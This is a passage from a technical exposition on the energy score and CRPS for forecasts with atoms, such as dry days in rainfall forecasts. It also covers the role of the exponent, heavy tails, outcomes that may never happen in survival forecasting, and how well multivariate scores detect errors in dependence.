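A forecaster can also have the right probability near zero but no atom. Suppose the forecaster spreads the 0.6 evenly over the range from 0 to 0.1 mm and leaves the wet part unchanged. The forecast now gives a completely dry day probability zero. Its distribution function differs from the true one only between 0 and 0.1 mm, where the gap shrinks steadily from 0.6 to 0, so the average loss is

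$$\int_0^{0.1} \big[0.6\,(1-10x)\big]^2\,dx = 0.012 \text{ mm}.$$

This is less than 1% of the honest forecaster's expected score, and about the same as the loss from reporting a 0.53 chance of a dry day instead of 0.6. The error at the threshold of exactly 0 mm is as large as it could be, since the forecaster reports 0 where the truth is 0.6, but a single threshold has no width and adds nothing to the integral. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), a memo by Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues for the European weather centre ECMWF, makes the general point that the CRPS summarises average performance and doesn't show performance at any particular threshold.

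If the forecaster spreads the atom over a narrower range of width $w$, the loss is $0.12w$. The loss from replacing an atom with a peak can therefore be arbitrarily small.

A small loss can still be easy to detect. If the two forecasts are otherwise identical, the one with the peak scores about 0.036 mm worse on dry days and 0.024 mm better on nearly all wet days. These differences vary so little that about 24 independent days are enough for the expected average difference to reach twice its standard error. That number hardly depends on the peak's width, because the mean and standard deviation of the difference shrink together as the peak narrows.

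The size of the loss matters when the forecasts also differ away from the atom. A forecaster who gives the correct probability of a dry day but gives wet days a mean of 6.5 mm instead of 5 mm loses 0.016 mm. The energy score ranks that forecaster below the one who rules out dry days.

For rounded data this tolerance is an advantage. A gauge that records to the nearest 0.1 mm reports zero for anything below 0.05 mm, so a recorded zero does not mean the day was dry. *Double zero-inflated spatio-temporal modeling of daily precipitation under detection thresholds* (2026) models dry days separately from days with rain too light to detect, and estimates what percentage of recorded zeros were wet days. A score that depended heavily on the difference between 0 and 0.03 mm would reward forecasters for predicting how the instrument rounds. With the energy score at $\beta = 1$, rounding to the nearest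 0.1 mm changes the score on any day by at most 0.05 mm.

The same tolerance is a defect when exact zeros matter. Climate models tend to produce too many days with very little rain. *Seasonal bias-correction of daily precipitation over France using a stitch model* (2025) calls this the drizzle effect and reports that it greatly distorts measures such as the number of cumulative dry days. The forecast with the narrow peak is an extreme case because it contains no dry days, yet its average loss is only 0.012 mm. A user who needs to count exact zeros can set forecast amounts below some threshold to zero, or add a separate score for the atom.

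The problem also affects models trained with the energy score. *Generalized Engression Models* (Shen, Guo and Bach, 2026) builds on engression, which trains a neural network to turn random noise into draws from the forecast by minimising the energy score. The draws vary continuously, so when the outcome is discrete the network spreads probability around the possible values instead of placing it on them. The score is strictly proper for discrete and mixed outcomes, but that does not help if the network can produce only peaks around those values. Narrowing an already narrow peak also improves the score very little. Shen and colleagues therefore pass the output through a fixed function that returns only permitted values, such as rounding for an ordered scale. For rain, replacing negative outputs with zero would create the atom at 0 mm.

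The choice of unit can also give small differences near zero too much weight. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* uses radar reflectivity in dBZ, a logarithmic unit. Values go down to −32.5 dBZ where the radar detects no echo, and the rain threshold is 10 dBZ. The range from no echo to the threshold is 42.5 dBZ, compared with 40 dBZ from the threshold to a violent storm at 50 dBZ. As a result, differences between values that all mean "no rain" dominate the CRPS. To fix this, the paper replaces every value below 10 dBZ with 10 dBZ, in both forecasts and observations. This creates an atom, and differences among values below the threshold no longer affect the score.

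### The role of the exponent

The ECMWF memo describes $\beta$ as controlling how strongly the score favours extreme errors. The exponent also determines how much an atom counts relative to the continuous part. A small exponent brings all nonzero distances closer to 1. For example, a distance of 10 mm counts 100 times as much as one of 0.1 mm when $\beta = 1$, but only about 1.6 times as much when $\beta = 0.1$.

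The table compares three mistakes in the rainfall forecast. Each entry is the average loss as a percentage of the honest forecaster's expected score for the same $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Dry probability 0.4 instead of 0.6 | Atom spread over 0 to 0.1 mm | Wet-day mean 10 mm instead of 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.25% | 0.07% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 0.75% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.25% | 38% | 0.6% |
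| Limit at 0 | 6.25% | 56% | 0% |

The first column of percentages is constant because the atom is at the lower end of an exponential distribution, so the expected loss and the honest score change with $\beta$ by the same factor. The other two columns move in opposite directions. The score penalizes doubling the wet-day mean more than reporting 0.4 for the dry probability when $\beta = 1$, but less when $\beta = 0.5$. A smaller exponent therefore makes the score better at separating an atom from a peak but gives less weight to errors in the amount of rain.

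*Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules* (Stock, 2022) recommends small values of $\beta$ because, in its simulations, a smaller $\beta$ usually made it easier to tell a wrong forecast from the true one. But those simulations used continuous distributions. For a mixed forecast, a very small $\beta$ would let small errors in the dry probability outweigh large errors in the amounts.

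As $\beta$ approaches 0, the power of any positive distance approaches 1, while a distance of exactly zero stays at zero. The energy score therefore tends to

$$\mathrm{ES}_0(P,y) = 1 - P(\{y\}) - \tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big),$$

where $P(\{y\})$ is the forecast probability of exactly $y$ and the sum runs over all atoms in the forecast. For the rainfall forecast the limit is 0.08 on a dry day and 0.68 on any wet day, whether 1 mm or 100 mm falls. Apart from a constant 0.5 on wet days, which is the same for every forecaster with an atom only at zero, this is half the Brier score for a dry day.

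The corresponding score divergence is $\tfrac12\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$, summed over the atoms of both distributions. It does not depend on the distances between atoms, and it is zero for any two forecasts with the same atoms, even if their continuous parts differ. The limit is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Stock derives this divergence for two continuous distributions, where it is zero, and for two discrete ones. The proof uses only the probability that two draws coincide, so it also covers mixed forecasts.

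When $\beta$ is exactly 0, however, the energy distance is always zero, as *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025) points out. This follows if $0^0$ counts as 1, because every distance, including the distance from an atom to itself, then contributes 1 and the terms cancel. The information about atoms is kept only in the limit as $\beta$ approaches 0 from above.

### Does the rescaled limit survive atoms?

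Because the limit is zero for continuous forecasts, Stock divides by $\beta$ first. As $\beta$ approaches 0, $(\|x\|^\beta-1)/\beta$ approaches $\log\|x\|$, and the subtracted constants cancel when two forecasts are compared. The result is a new score,

$$S_{\log}(P,y) = E\log\|X-y\| - \tfrac12E\log\|X-X'\|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are now draws from the whole forecast. Stock states that it is strictly proper for continuous distributions with bounded densities and finite second moments. The printed theorem omits the factor one half, and its proof assumes that the logarithm is continuous at zero, which it is not. The result with the factor restored is nevertheless correct. The characteristic-function formula for the energy distance, divided by $\beta$, gives the score divergence directly. For a single quantity it is

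$$d_{\log}(P,Q) = \frac14\int\frac{|\varphi_P(t)-\varphi_Q(t)|^2}{|t|}\,dt,$$

which is zero only when $P = Q$.

The score is infinite or undefined when the forecast has an atom. Two draws from the rainfall forecast are both exactly 0 mm with probability 0.36, so $E\log|X-X'|$ is minus infinity, and subtracting half of it adds infinity to the score. The score is therefore infinite on a wet day, when the first term is finite, and undefined on a dry day, when the first term is minus infinity.

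We can avoid the undefined value by subtracting the same constant from every forecast's rescaled energy score and then taking the limit of the scores themselves. But every forecast with an atom at 0 mm then gets minus infinity on dry days and plus infinity on wet days, whether it gives a dry day a 1% or a 99% chance.

The integral gives the same answer. The characteristic function of a continuous distribution with a bounded density shrinks fast enough at high frequencies for the integral to be finite, but an atom's contribution does not shrink. If two forecasts give different probabilities to an atom, the squared difference between their characteristic functions stays away from zero on average, and the integral is infinite even after dividing by $|t|$.

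The one exception is when both forecasts have the same atoms with the same probabilities. The atoms then cancel, and the divergence is finite. For example, doubling the wet-day mean gives a divergence of about 0.018. The rescaled limit can therefore compare the continuous parts of two such forecasts, even though neither has a usable score of its own.

Ensembles have the same difficulty. One of the estimators Stock proposes leaves out the distance from each member to itself, which avoids the logarithm of zero as long as all members differ. But an ensemble with 12 zeros and eight positive amounts contains 66 pairs of identical zeros, and each pair adds a logarithm of zero to the sum.

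## When is the score finite, and when is it not?

Unlike the logarithm of distance, the energy score with a positive exponent has no difficulty at an atom, because a distance of zero simply contributes zero. Only very large distances can make the score infinite. For any forecast with finite expected distances,

$$0 \le \mathrm{ES}_\beta(P,y) \le E\|X-y\|^\beta.$$

The upper bound holds because the score is this expected distance minus a nonnegative term. The lower bound holds because the score is half the squared energy distance between the forecast and a distribution that puts all its probability on $y$. For $\beta \le 1$, the lower bound also follows from the triangle inequality, since $\|X-X'\|^\beta$ is at most $\|X-y\|^\beta + \|X'-y\|^\beta$.

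A forecast therefore has a finite score whenever $E\|X\|^\beta$, its moment of order $\beta$, is finite. This holds for every outcome $y$, because $\|x-y\|^\beta$ is at most $2(\|x\|^\beta+\|y\|^\beta)$ for $\beta < 2$. It also holds whether or not the forecast has atoms or gaps. Every ensemble of finite values meets the condition for every $\beta$, and so does the rainfall forecast, because an exponential tail has finite moments of all orders.

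### Small changes in the forecast

With $\beta = 1$, a change in the forecast that is small in Wasserstein distance can change the score only a little. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one distribution into another. For a single quantity, it equals $\int |F-G|\,dx$.

Suppose two forecasts are a Wasserstein distance $w$ apart. Pair a draw $X$ from one with a draw $Z$ from the other so that $E\|X-Z\| = w$, and let $X'$ and $Z'$ be an independent pair of the same kind. By the triangle inequality,

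$$\begin{aligned} \big|E\|X-y\| - E\|Z-y\|\big| &\le E\|X-Z\| = w, \\ \tfrac12\big|E\|X-X'\| - E\|Z-Z'\|\big| &\le \tfrac12\big(E\|X-Z\| + E\|X'-Z'\|\big) = w. \end{aligned}$$

The two scores therefore differ by at most $2w$, whatever the outcome. Spreading the rainfall forecast's atom over the range from 0 to 0.1 mm moves a probability of 0.6 by 0.05 mm on average, so $w$ is 0.03 mm. No day's score can then change by more than 0.06 mm, and a dry day's score changes by 0.036 mm.

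The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. A forecaster who is certain of 10 mm scores 10 mm on a dry day. Moving 1% of the probability to 0 mm lowers the score to 9.801 mm. This change of 0.199 mm is 1.99 times $w$, which is 0.1 mm here.

For $\beta < 1$ the same argument gives a bound of $2w^\beta$. For $\beta > 1$ no bound holds for all outcomes, because the same shift in the forecast changes the penalty more when the outcome is farther away. With $\beta = 1.5$, changing a single-value forecast from 0 to 1 adds about 15 to the penalty when the outcome is −100.

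The average loss has a tighter bound. *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels* (Colasanto, Focardi and colleagues, 2026) proves that for distributions on a bounded region, the score divergence is at most $w^\beta$, with equality only if the two distributions are identical or each is a single atom. The proof uses the Hilbert-space picture, in which the distance between two mean vectors is at most the average distance between paired vectors, $E\|X-Z\|^{\beta/2}$. This average is at most $w^{\beta/2}$ because the power is less than 1, and squaring gives the bound.

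The reverse does not hold, since the average loss can be small even when the Wasserstein distance is large. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2017) shows that the energy distance can be much smaller than the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a conflict has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths and otherwise causes none. A forecast that gives no deaths a probability of 100% has a Wasserstein distance of 10 deaths from the truth, but its average loss is only $0.01^2 \times 1{,}000 = 0.1$ deaths.

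### Forecasts with no outcomes in common

Two forecasts have disjoint support if no outcome is possible under both. In the simplest case, one forecast puts probability 1 on 0 and the other puts probability 1 on $\theta \neq 0$. With $\beta = 1$, the squared energy distance is $2|\theta|$ and the score divergence is $|\theta|$, which shrinks to zero as $\theta$ approaches 0.

Other common measures do not decrease as $\theta$ approaches zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the score divergence of the logarithmic score, averages the logarithm of the ratio of true to forecast probability. It is infinite for every $\theta$ other than zero, because the forecast gives no probability to the value that is certain to occur. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024) point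 out in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* that this distance equals 1, its maximum, for any two separate atoms, however close they are.

| True distribution | Forecast | Score divergence, $\beta=1$ (mm) | Wasserstein distance (mm) | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 mm | Certain 10 mm | 10 | 10 | 1 | infinite |
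| Certain 0 mm | Certain 0.1 mm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | infinite |
| Rainfall forecast | Its atom spread over 0 to 0.1 mm | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.6 | infinite |
| Rainfall forecast | Dry probability 0.5 instead of 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.020 |

Mixed forecasts often have this problem in part, as in the third row, where the forecast gives zero probability to an atom that exists. *Energy Balancing of Covariate Distributions* (2020) uses energy distance to make groups in a study comparable, and describes the distance's stability under such shifts as an advantage over the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

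### Heavy tails

The moment condition fails for distributions with very heavy tails. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, with distribution function $F(x) = \tfrac12 + \arctan(x)/\pi$. For large $x$, the probability of exceeding $x$ falls only as fast as $1/x$, so the distribution has no mean. With $\beta = 1$, both expected distances in the energy score are infinite, and their difference is undefined.

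The CRPS integral is nevertheless finite. In the tails, the gap between the forecast's distribution function and the outcome's step function is about $1/(\pi|x|)$. The CRPS integrates the square of this gap, and that integral converges even though the integral of the gap itself diverges. The CRPS is $2\log 2/\pi \approx 0.44$ for an outcome of 0 and about 8.3 for an outcome of 10. The usual identity between the CRPS and the energy score with $\beta = 1$ therefore holds only for forecasts with a finite mean.

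The form of the score determines how heavy the tail can be while the score stays finite. Suppose the probability that the absolute value exceeds $x$ falls like $x^{-a}$.

| Tail exponent $a$ | Expected distances ($\beta=1$) | CRPS integral for one outcome | Honest forecaster's expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | finite | finite | finite |
| Above ½, up to 1 | infinite | finite | infinite |
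| ½ or less | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Gneiting and Raftery similarly extend the energy score to every distribution by defining it through the characteristic-function integral. For a general $\beta$, the limits 1 and ½ in the table become $\beta$ and $\beta/2$.

The last column shows why strict propriety holds only under certain conditions. Gneiting and Raftery state that the CRPS is proper for all distributions on the real line but strictly proper only for those with a finite mean. If the truth is a Cauchy distribution, the entropy $\int G(1-G)\,dx$ is infinite, so every forecast has an infinite expected score, including the true distribution. The energy score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite moment of order $\beta$. Waghmare and Ziegel give the equivalent condition for kernel scores in general, that the entropy be finite.

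Two forecasters can still be compared on the same outcomes when both expected scores are infinite. Suppose the truth is a Cauchy distribution centred at 0, which one forecaster reports correctly, while the other reports the same distribution centred at 1. Shifting the forecast by 1 has the same effect as shifting the outcome by 1 the other way, so the two scores never differ by more than 1. The expected difference is $\int(F-G)^2\,dx$, about 0.15 in favour of the forecaster who reports the truth. As outcomes accumulate, the average difference converges to this value, even though each average score grows without limit.

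A smaller exponent also makes the score finite. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, the Cauchy forecast scores $\sqrt2 - 1$, about 0.41, when the outcome is 0, and its expected score is exactly 1 when the outcome is drawn from the same Cauchy distribution. But large errors then count for less relative to small ones.

### Outcomes that may never happen

No choice of $\beta$ helps when the forecast has an atom at infinity. Suppose a doctor predicts when a patient's illness will return. With probability 0.2 it never does. Otherwise the waiting time is exponential with a mean of 10 months, so the probability of a return within $x$ months is

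$$F(x) = 0.8\,(1-e^{-x/10}).$$

The forecast's distribution function $F$ levels off at 0.8 instead of rising to 1, because the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the illness never returns. If the illness returns in month $y$, the CRPS integrand is $(1-F(x))^2$ for every later $x$. It never falls below $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the integral is infinite. If the illness never returns, the integrand is $F(x)^2$, which approaches 0.64, so the integral is again infinite. The expected distances are also infinite, because "never" is infinitely far from any date.

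Any forecast that gives "never" a positive probability gets an infinite penalty if the illness returns, and any forecast that gives "never" a probability below 1 gets an infinite penalty if it doesn't. So if the true probability of "never" is 0.2, every possible forecast, including the honest one, has an infinite expected score.

An obvious repair is to stop the clock at some time $T$ and to record "never" and all later dates as $T$. For a return in month $y$ before $T$, the penalty becomes

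$$\int_0^y F(x)^2\,dx + \int_y^T (1-F(x))^2\,dx,$$

where $(1-F(x))^2 = 0.04 + 0.32e^{-x/10} + 0.64e^{-x/5}$. The penalty is finite, but it contains the term $0.04\,(T-y)$, which grows in proportion to the time remaining. If the illness returns in month 10, the penalty is 3.3 months for $T = 30$, 6.3 for $T = 100$ and 14.3 for $T = 300$. The term due to "never" accounts for 0.8, 3.6 and 11.6 months of these totals.

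The choice of $T$ can therefore change which forecaster scores better. Suppose one forecaster has the timing right but gives "never" a probability of 0.3, while another has that probability right but forecasts a mean of 15 months for returns. With $T = 30$, the first loses 0.16 months on average and the second loses 0.28. With $T = 100$, the losses are 0.85 and 0.32, which reverses the ranking.

### A fixed horizon

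Cutting the score off at a horizon keeps it finite, and is also a reasonable choice when users care only about what happens before a deadline. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* shows that the CRPS cut off at a horizon is strictly proper for the part of the forecast before the horizon, meaning that a forecast gets the best expected score exactly when it matches the true probabilities up to that time. The method also covers events that may never occur, keeps the original unit, and counts equal gaps between dates before the horizon equally.

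The drawback is that the score does not depend on how the forecast distributes probability after the horizon. At 30 months, the patient's forecast leaves a 24% chance that the illness has not returned, and the score is the same however the forecaster divides this between "later" and "never".

The paper applies the score to forecasts of when rivers in an Australian catchment would first exceed flood levels, with a horizon of 168 hours. For more than 81% of forecast issue times, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the horizon. An ensemble member that never crosses the level counts as 168 hours. The two forecasting systems had mean scores of 3.29 and 3.74 hours for minor floods.

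In a simulation in the same paper, the horizon changed the ranking of two forecasters, as it does for the two forecasts of the patient's illness. At a horizon of 6 months, a forecaster who knew more but predicted failures too late beat a less informed, well-calibrated one, scoring 0.380 against 0.440. At 12 months, the less informed forecaster won, scoring 0.920 against 0.943.

The cut-off must apply to the forecast as well as to the outcome. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a "survival-CRPS" that uses the full CRPS when the event occurs by $T$ and $\int_0^T F^2\,dx$ when it does not, and described it as proper. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) showed that it is not proper. Beyond $T$, the forecast enters the score only through $(1-F)^2$, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming that the event is certain to have happened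 by then. For the patient, the best report would give "never" a probability of zero.

In medical studies the horizon often varies, because patients leave at different times. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) handles this by applying each possible cut-off to the forecast and averaging the resulting scores over the cut-offs compatible with what was observed. The score remains proper if leaving time is independent of event time, given what is known about the patient, and if the distribution of leaving times is correct. For a return in month $y$, the term $0.04\,(T-y)$ then becomes 0.04 times the expected remaining follow-up after $y$, so the design of the study determines the weight of "never".

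The distribution of leaving times must also be the same for all forecasters. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) gives a related score that is proper if its weights are correct, but the correct weights depend on the distribution of event times, which the forecasters are trying to predict. In experiments, Jonkers and colleagues found that computing such weights from each forecast could reverse rankings.

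### A bounded time scale or a bounded kernel

A forecaster who wants to keep "never" distinct from "later" can map time onto a bounded interval. One such map is

$$v(t) = 1-e^{-t/c}, \qquad v(\text{never}) = 1,$$

where $c$ is a time scale chosen in advance. The score uses $v(t)$ in place of $t$ for both the forecast and the outcome. All distances are then at most 1, so the energy score is finite for every forecast. Because no two times have the same value of $v$, no information is lost and the score is strictly proper for the whole distribution, including the probability of "never".

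*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes the general method, in which any map applied to a single quantity corresponds to a weight inside the CRPS integral. Here the weight at time $t$ is $e^{-t/c}/c$. Apart from the factor $1/c$, the resulting score is the fixed-horizon score averaged over random horizons with mean $c$, so early dates count for more. With $c = 30$ months, the gap between months 0 and 10 has length 0.28 after the map, the gap between months 100 and 110 has length only 0.01, and a very late date is almost the same as "never".

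The other possibility is to leave time as it is and replace distance by a bounded function in a kernel score, such as

$$h(t,t') = 1-e^{-|t-t'|/\lambda}.$$

We can then set $h$ to 1 between "never" and any date, and to 0 between "never" and itself. In the Hilbert space, this makes the vector for "never" perpendicular to the vectors for all dates. Bach and colleagues list the Laplace kernel, which is the one used here, among those that give every distribution a different mean vector. The resulting score is strictly proper for all distributions, with no condition on moments, so it also works for the Cauchy distribution.

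With this kernel, equal gaps count equally wherever they occur, but gaps much longer than $\lambda$ all count nearly the same. With $\lambda = 10$ months, a single-date forecast that is wrong by 50 months scores 0.993, and one that is wrong by 500 months scores 1.000. The score has no unit. As with the Gaussian kernel earlier, converting the data to another unit without converting $\lambda$ can change the rankings. The R package that Allen describes includes a Gaussian-kernel score with a fixed width, so users set the width relative to their data by choosing the data's unit.

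The table applies the three remedies to the two mistaken forecasts of the patient's illness. Losses are in months for the fixed horizon and have no unit otherwise, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | Time scale | Loss from giving "never" 0.3 instead of 0.2 | Loss from a mean of 15 months instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | $T = 30$ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Fixed horizon | $T = 100$ | 0.85 | 0.32 |
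| Bounded time scale | $c = 10$ | 0.0033 | 0.0076 |
| Bounded time scale | $c = 100$ | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| Bounded kernel | $\lambda = 10$ | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
| Bounded kernel | $\lambda = 100$ | 0.0095 | 0.0025 |

The bounded time scale reverses the ranking in the same way as the fixed horizon. The bounded kernel gives a better score to the forecaster with the right probability of "never" at both widths, because it places "never" far from every date even when $\lambda$ is small. All three remedies need a time scale, and a forecaster who doesn't know it when reporting cannot tell how much "never" will count. When a decision has a natural deadline, the fixed horizon is the easiest to justify because the deadline sets the scale.

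## What does the energy score add to the CRPS?

For a single quantity with β = 1, the energy score and the CRPS are the same score, provided the forecast has a finite mean. Stock proves this by counting thresholds. The distance between two numbers is the total length of the thresholds $u$ that lie between them. A threshold separates two independent draws from $F$ with probability $2F(u)(1-F(u))$, so

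$$\tfrac12E|X-X'| = \int F(u)\,(1-F(u))\,du.$$

A threshold below the outcome $y$ separates it from a draw with probability $F(u)$, and a threshold at or above $y$ does so with probability $1-F(u)$. Subtracting the spread term at each threshold gives

$$\begin{aligned} F - F(1-F) &= F^2 && \text{for } u < y, \\ (1-F) - F(1-F) &= (1-F)^2 && \text{for } u \ge y, \end{aligned}$$

which is the CRPS integrand. The argument holds whether or not $F$ has jumps. For one gauge, then, the energy score adds only the choice of β, which changes how much an atom counts relative to the amounts. The larger difference appears when a forecast covers several quantities, because the CRPS has to score each one separately.

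### A rain forecast for two gauges

Suppose rainfall at each of two gauges follows the distribution used so far, with a 0.6 chance of a dry day and a mean of 5 mm on wet days. Nearby gauges tend to be dry on the same days, so the joint forecast might have the probabilities in the middle column below. The last column shows the probabilities if the gauges were independent.

| Outcome | Where the probability lies | Joint forecast | Independent gauges |
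|---|---|---|---|
| Both dry | the single point (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Only gauge 1 wet | along one axis | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Only gauge 2 wet | along the other axis | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Both wet | spread over the area between the axes | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Only the first row is an atom. In the next two rows, no single outcome has positive probability, but all of the probability lies on a line. A line has no area, so an ordinary two-dimensional density cannot describe these rows. The energy score needs no change, because the distance between any two of these points is an ordinary number.

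To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the amounts at the two gauges are independent when both are wet. Two draws differ at a gauge unless both are dry there, and the gap is also exponential with mean 5 mm. The expected distance is 5 mm if the draws differ at one gauge and $5\,[1+\log(1+\sqrt2)/\sqrt2] = 8.12$ mm if they differ at both. The joint forecast gives these cases probabilities 0.22 and 0.53, so two draws are 5.40 mm apart on average. The honest forecaster's expected score is half of this, 2.70 mm. On a day when both gauges are dry, the score is 3.43 − 2.70 = 0.73 mm.

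### What it costs to ignore dependence

A simpler example shows how the score responds to dependence. Suppose each of the two gauges records only wet (1) or dry (0), each with probability one half, and the gauges always agree. One forecaster reports this joint distribution. Another gives the right probabilities for each gauge but treats the gauges as independent, so assigns probability ¼ to each of the four combinations.

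The CRPS at each gauge is 0.25 for both forecasters, whatever happens, so the sum over gauges is always 0.5 and does not distinguish them. For the energy score, a draw from the first forecast matches the outcome half of the time and is $\sqrt2$ away otherwise. Two draws from that forecast also match half of the time and are $\sqrt2$ apart otherwise, so the score is $\sqrt2/2 - \sqrt2/4 = 0.354$. Under the second forecast, the distance from a draw to the outcome is 0, 1, 1 or $\sqrt2$ with equal probability, which averages 0.854. Two draws are also 0.854 apart on average, so the score is $0.854 - 0.854/2 = 0.427$.

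Assuming independence thus raises the expected score by 21%, only because the diagonal of the square is shorter than two sides together. The two forecasts would score the same if the diagonal counted as 2, as it does when we add up the distances at each gauge or set β = 2. For a general β, the increase as a share of the honest score is $2^{-\beta/2}-\tfrac12$. This is 9.5% for β = 1.5 and 34% for β = 0.5, and it approaches 50% as β approaches 0.

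The cost is smaller in the rainfall example. If two forecasts have the right distribution at each gauge and differ only in the probability that both are dry, the score divergence is

$$d(P,Q) = 0.94\,(p_{00}-q_{00})^2 \text{ mm},$$

where $p_{00}$ and $q_{00}$ are the forecast and true probabilities of that event. A forecaster who assumes independence reports 0.36 instead of 0.50 and loses 0.018 mm, or 0.7% of the honest score. Had the two gauges always recorded exactly the same amount, the same assumption would cost 0.14 mm, or 6.2%. *Dependence uncertainty bounds for the energy score and the multivariate Gini mean* (2020) studies the general version of this problem: how far the score can vary when the distribution of each quantity is known but the dependence is not.

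### Is the score sensitive enough?

Small percentages like these gave the energy score a reputation for missing errors in dependence. The criticism goes back largely to *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* (Pinson and Tastu, 2013). Pinson and Tastu simulated 1,000 outcomes from a two-dimensional normal distribution, scored the true distribution and various wrong ones using 1,000 draws from each, and reported the relative increase in the average score. A wrong correlation raised the score most when the two quantities were perfectly correlated and the forecaster assumed independence. They derived the exact increase for this case, 7.4%. This maximum rises with the number of quantities but stays below 15%. With a true correlation of 0.8 and a forecast of 0.4, the increase was under 2%.

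Errors in the mean had far larger effects, but the plots include mean errors of more than ten standard deviations. The limits of 7.4% and 15% hold only for normal distributions, since the wet-or-dry example exceeds both.

In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) repeated the experiment and disputed the conclusion. They found the same small percentages but argued that these do not measure how well a score separates forecasts. They thought the difference in scores should be judged against its random variation, so they used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error.

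Their argument is convincing because adding the same constant to every score changes the percentages but not which forecaster scores better or how soon we can tell. The earlier examples with one gauge also support it, since replacing the atom with a narrow peak worsened the score much less than misstating the dry probability but took far fewer days to detect. In the wet-or-dry example, the forecaster who assumes independence scores 0.073 worse every day, so the difference has no random variation. In the rainfall example, where the loss is only 0.7%, it takes roughly 250 independent days for the expected average difference to reach twice its standard error.

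Ziel and Berk compared the energy score with two alternatives, using 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast. The variogram score is based on differences between pairs of quantities, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means and covariances. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the average energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. The test statistics differed much less between scores. With a true correlation of 0, the energy score's statistic was about 4 or more once the forecast correlation reached −0.5 or 0.4. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal distributions best, reached that level at −0.4 or 0.4, and the variogram score at −0.5 or 0.6.

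Another of their simulations is closer to mixed data. It adds a peak of 5 units to one of three normally distributed quantities, chosen at random, like a household that takes one shower each morning at an unpredictable hour. One of the wrong forecasts gives each hour the right probability of a peak but places the peaks independently, so some mornings have no shower and others have three. The CRPS could not distinguish this forecast from the truth, because the distribution at each hour is correct. With only 32 outcomes, the energy score's average test statistic was between about 4 and 14 for all seven wrong forecasts. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed on some of them.

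### Evidence that favours other scores

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 and compared it with the energy score for 5 and 15 quantities with normal or Poisson distributions. According to *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021), only the variogram score with exponent 0.5 consistently ranked the forecasts correctly, and the energy score responded weakly to errors in the dependence between quantities. Scheuerer and Hamill compared average scores without a significance test.

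Alexander and colleagues ran a larger comparison with financial data. They fitted eight models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each data set. Each model in turn served as the truth and generated 5,000 outcomes at each of 50 to 82 dates. On average, the energy score of a forecast was 1.23 times the score of the true model. The ratios for variogram scores with exponents 0.5, 1 and 2 were 2.79, 5.30 and 78.13.

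The study's own results show that these ratios have the same weakness as Pinson and Tastu's percentages. The variogram score with exponent 2 had by far the highest ratio but was the least reliable. When the true model had changing correlations, this score favoured a wrong model on 50% to 54% of single outcomes. The rate was 31% to 32% for the variogram score with exponent 0.5 and about 40% for the energy score and the variogram score with exponent 1.

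The error rates are better evidence, but they don't reflect the size of the differences. For one gauge, a forecast that gives a dry day probability 1 scores better than the true rainfall forecast on 64% of days, but its average score is clearly worse because it scores so badly on the other days. A difference can therefore be easy to detect even when the error rate is high. The models differed in their distributions for single series as well as in dependence, so the study does not isolate errors in dependence.

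Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, used a significance test and still found the energy score weak. They constructed 19 kinds of error in forecasts of 16 to 4,096 quantities and set the size of each error so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes. The table shows the detection rates for other scores at the best ensemble size, averaged over the number of quantities. An uninformative score would have a detection rate of about 0.05.

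| Error in the forecast | Average CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean for every quantity | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Missing skewness | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Missing correlation between all quantities | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Missing correlation within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| One peak instead of two | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

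The energy score detects a wrong mean almost as well as the average CRPS does, but it is poor at detecting the other errors in the table, including skewness, which is an error in the separate distributions. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy score would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to detect missing correlations as well as the logarithmic score does.

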